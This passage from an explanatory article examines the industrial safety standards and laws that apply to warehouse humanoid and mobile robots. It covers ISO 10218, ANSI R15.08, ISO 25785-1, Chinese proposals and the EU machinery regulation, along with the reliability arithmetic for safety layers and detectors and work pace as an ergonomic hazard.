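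People who come in to clear faults are the hardest to protect, and many of the people injured by conventional robots were doing this. Separation monitoring would stop the robot every time someone came to clear a fault, so the operator needs a mode that lets a person work close to it. Hartmann and colleagues, who compare the old and new industrial standards discussed below, list a new function that keeps a robot from restarting until someone resets it. The driverless forklift in the Washington State death lacked this function.

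The function works only if people use it. Suppose a robot handles 224 items an hour and fails on 1% of them, and each failure takes two minutes to fix if the worker stops and restarts the robot properly. The robot would lose about four and a half minutes an hour, or 7% of its output, which is enough to tempt people to skip the procedure.

### What the standards require in late 2026

No single standard covers a humanoid with a learned policy in a warehouse. Several cover parts of it:

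| Standard or law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots (US) | Part 1 reaffirmed in 2026, Part 2 from 2023, Part 3 from 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |
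| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery in general | Replaces the current directive in early 2027 |

The most detailed standard is ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that its chapter on design had tripled in length since the 2011 edition. The chapter now treats distance monitoring and force limiting as integrated safety functions, requires a robot arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, and requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole job, as the chess accident shows.

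The standard requires more reliable safety functions for more dangerous arms. An arm that weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second is Class I, and its safety functions need only performance level b. Any other arm is Class II, and its safety functions need level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Automation World reports that Digit's safety controller meets level d.

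But ISO 10218 covers robot arms, not robots that travel. The published scope of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes places open to the public and hazards from the movement of a robot mounted on a mobile platform.

The American R15.08 series, which covers mobile robots, divides responsibility between the manufacturer, the firm that installs the robots and the employer that uses them. ANSI explains that the series is meant for workplaces where people have been trained to deal with the robots. The thousands of seasonal workers Amazon hires before Prime Day would test that assumption. ISO is also preparing an international standard for industrial mobile robots, but it is covering balancing robots in a separate project.

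That project is ISO 25785-1, which covers robots with legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power", in workplaces closed to the public. ISO plans a second part on how to integrate them into a job. In July 2025 Automation World reported that the first part should take three to four years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to be working outside safety cages by about spring 2028. The first ones to do so may therefore arrive before the standard is finished.

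China is also developing standards for humanoid robots. In August its industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December the ministry opened a week of consultation on plans for compulsory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. A related ethics plan would give each robot a code that nobody can alter, which could help investigators trace a machine after an accident.

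The ISO and American standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but the EU's machinery rules are binding. The new regulation still requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks before they sell a machine, and it adds duties for software. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must protect safety software against corruption, and software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Regulators can ask for those records, but the public has no right to them, so outsiders may still lack information about near misses.

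The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, whereas manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. A camera system that learns to detect people and triggers a stop is an obvious example of such a component. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that the developer trains once and freezes, since its behaviour does not evolve after it leaves the factory. If the rule excludes frozen networks, it will miss many of the systems it seems intended to cover.

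### Are separate safety layers enough?

The argument for a separate safety layer is that it limits the worst case, while training mostly improves the average. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, makes this distinction in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), and the title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) reflects the same position. A speed limit works equally well however good or bad the learned policy is. Given how policies behave in tests with a person or animal in the way, letting one near workers without such a limit would be reckless.

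On the other side, Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decision-making. He thinks that companies should show how their robots learn from every failure. iMerit sells data services to companies that train such systems, so he has an interest in this answer, but he has a point. How often people get hurt depends on the policy as well as the safety layer:

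collisions per hour = dangerous approaches per hour × share of them that the layer misses

Suppose that a policy would hit someone twice an hour if nothing stopped it, and that the safety layer fails to prevent one in 100,000 of those collisions. The robot would then hit someone twice every 100,000 hours, or four times a year for every 100 full-time workers who spend their shifts near it. This collision rate is about two thirds of the 2023 rate of serious injuries from all causes at Amazon's warehouses. Not every collision injures someone, but a layer that works 99.999% of the time would still be inadequate for this policy. With the same layer, a policy that made a tenth as many dangerous approaches would cause 0.4 collisions a year per 100 workers.

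Adding a second sensor that misses one approach in 1,000 would cut collisions even more, by a factor of 1,000, if the two sensors fail independently. But they often won't, since a worker kneeling behind a pallet, for example, may be both below the scanner's beam and out of the camera's view.

The fixed layer and the learned part are also becoming harder to separate. Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and an Nvidia computer to detect people, so the function meant to protect them from a learned system is itself partly learned. Performance levels were designed mainly for hardware faults, so they indicate how rarely the computer breaks down but do not measure how often a working network fails to recognise someone.

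Testing can't quickly show that a detector is reliable. To establish with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a failure. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, about 2% of that. Earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours include few chances for a detector to miss a person. Agility says it is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions, and that it wants the specification to require measured performance and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring would help most if companies published the results.

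Developers should keep a fixed layer that doesn't depend on learning, such as a cap on speed and force, and use learned detection only to restrict the robot further. If the detector misses someone, the robot is no more dangerous than it would have been without the detector. The robot would be slower than Bricher and Müller's, which got its 15% saving by speeding up when the network detected nobody nearby.

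### Pace as a hazard of the robot system

Even a perfect safety layer wouldn't prevent strain injuries. The general standard on machine safety, ISO 12100, lists repetitive activity among its ergonomic hazards, with musculoskeletal disorders as a possible result. Hartmann and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-1 now leaves the method of risk assessment entirely to ISO 12100, so a manufacturer who follows the rules should at least consider repetition. The standards provide formulas, force limits and reliability levels for collisions, but no equivalent number exists for how often a robot may present a person with the next item.

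The published scope of ISO 10218-2 doesn't mention work pace. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview of robot risks from the federal research institute NIOSH, lists being struck, crushed, tripped, distracted and stressed, but not work pace or repetition. It mentions repetitive work only as something robots take over from people. Hamrikova and colleagues found that research on collaborative robots warns about repetitive arm movements and awkward postures but has no common method for assessing psychological strain. Researchers on humanoids have similar priorities. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls.

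European law comes closest to treating the pace of work as part of a machine's design. Both the current directive and the regulation that replaces it require designers to reduce fatigue and stress, and they list avoiding a machine-determined work rate among the principles to follow. The machine sets the rate at a pod station where the next shelf is always waiting, or for a worker who has to keep three stowing robots supplied. The duty also applies to companies that build machinery for their own use, as Amazon does.

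The principle is more direct than anything in the American rules, but it sets no numerical limit. An inspector in Hamburg who thought Amazon's touch-sensing robot set too fast a pace could cite the clause, but would then have to show what pace would be acceptable. The designer also controls only part of the problem, because even if a station let workers call for the next pod when they were ready, the employer could still discipline those who called for the fewest.
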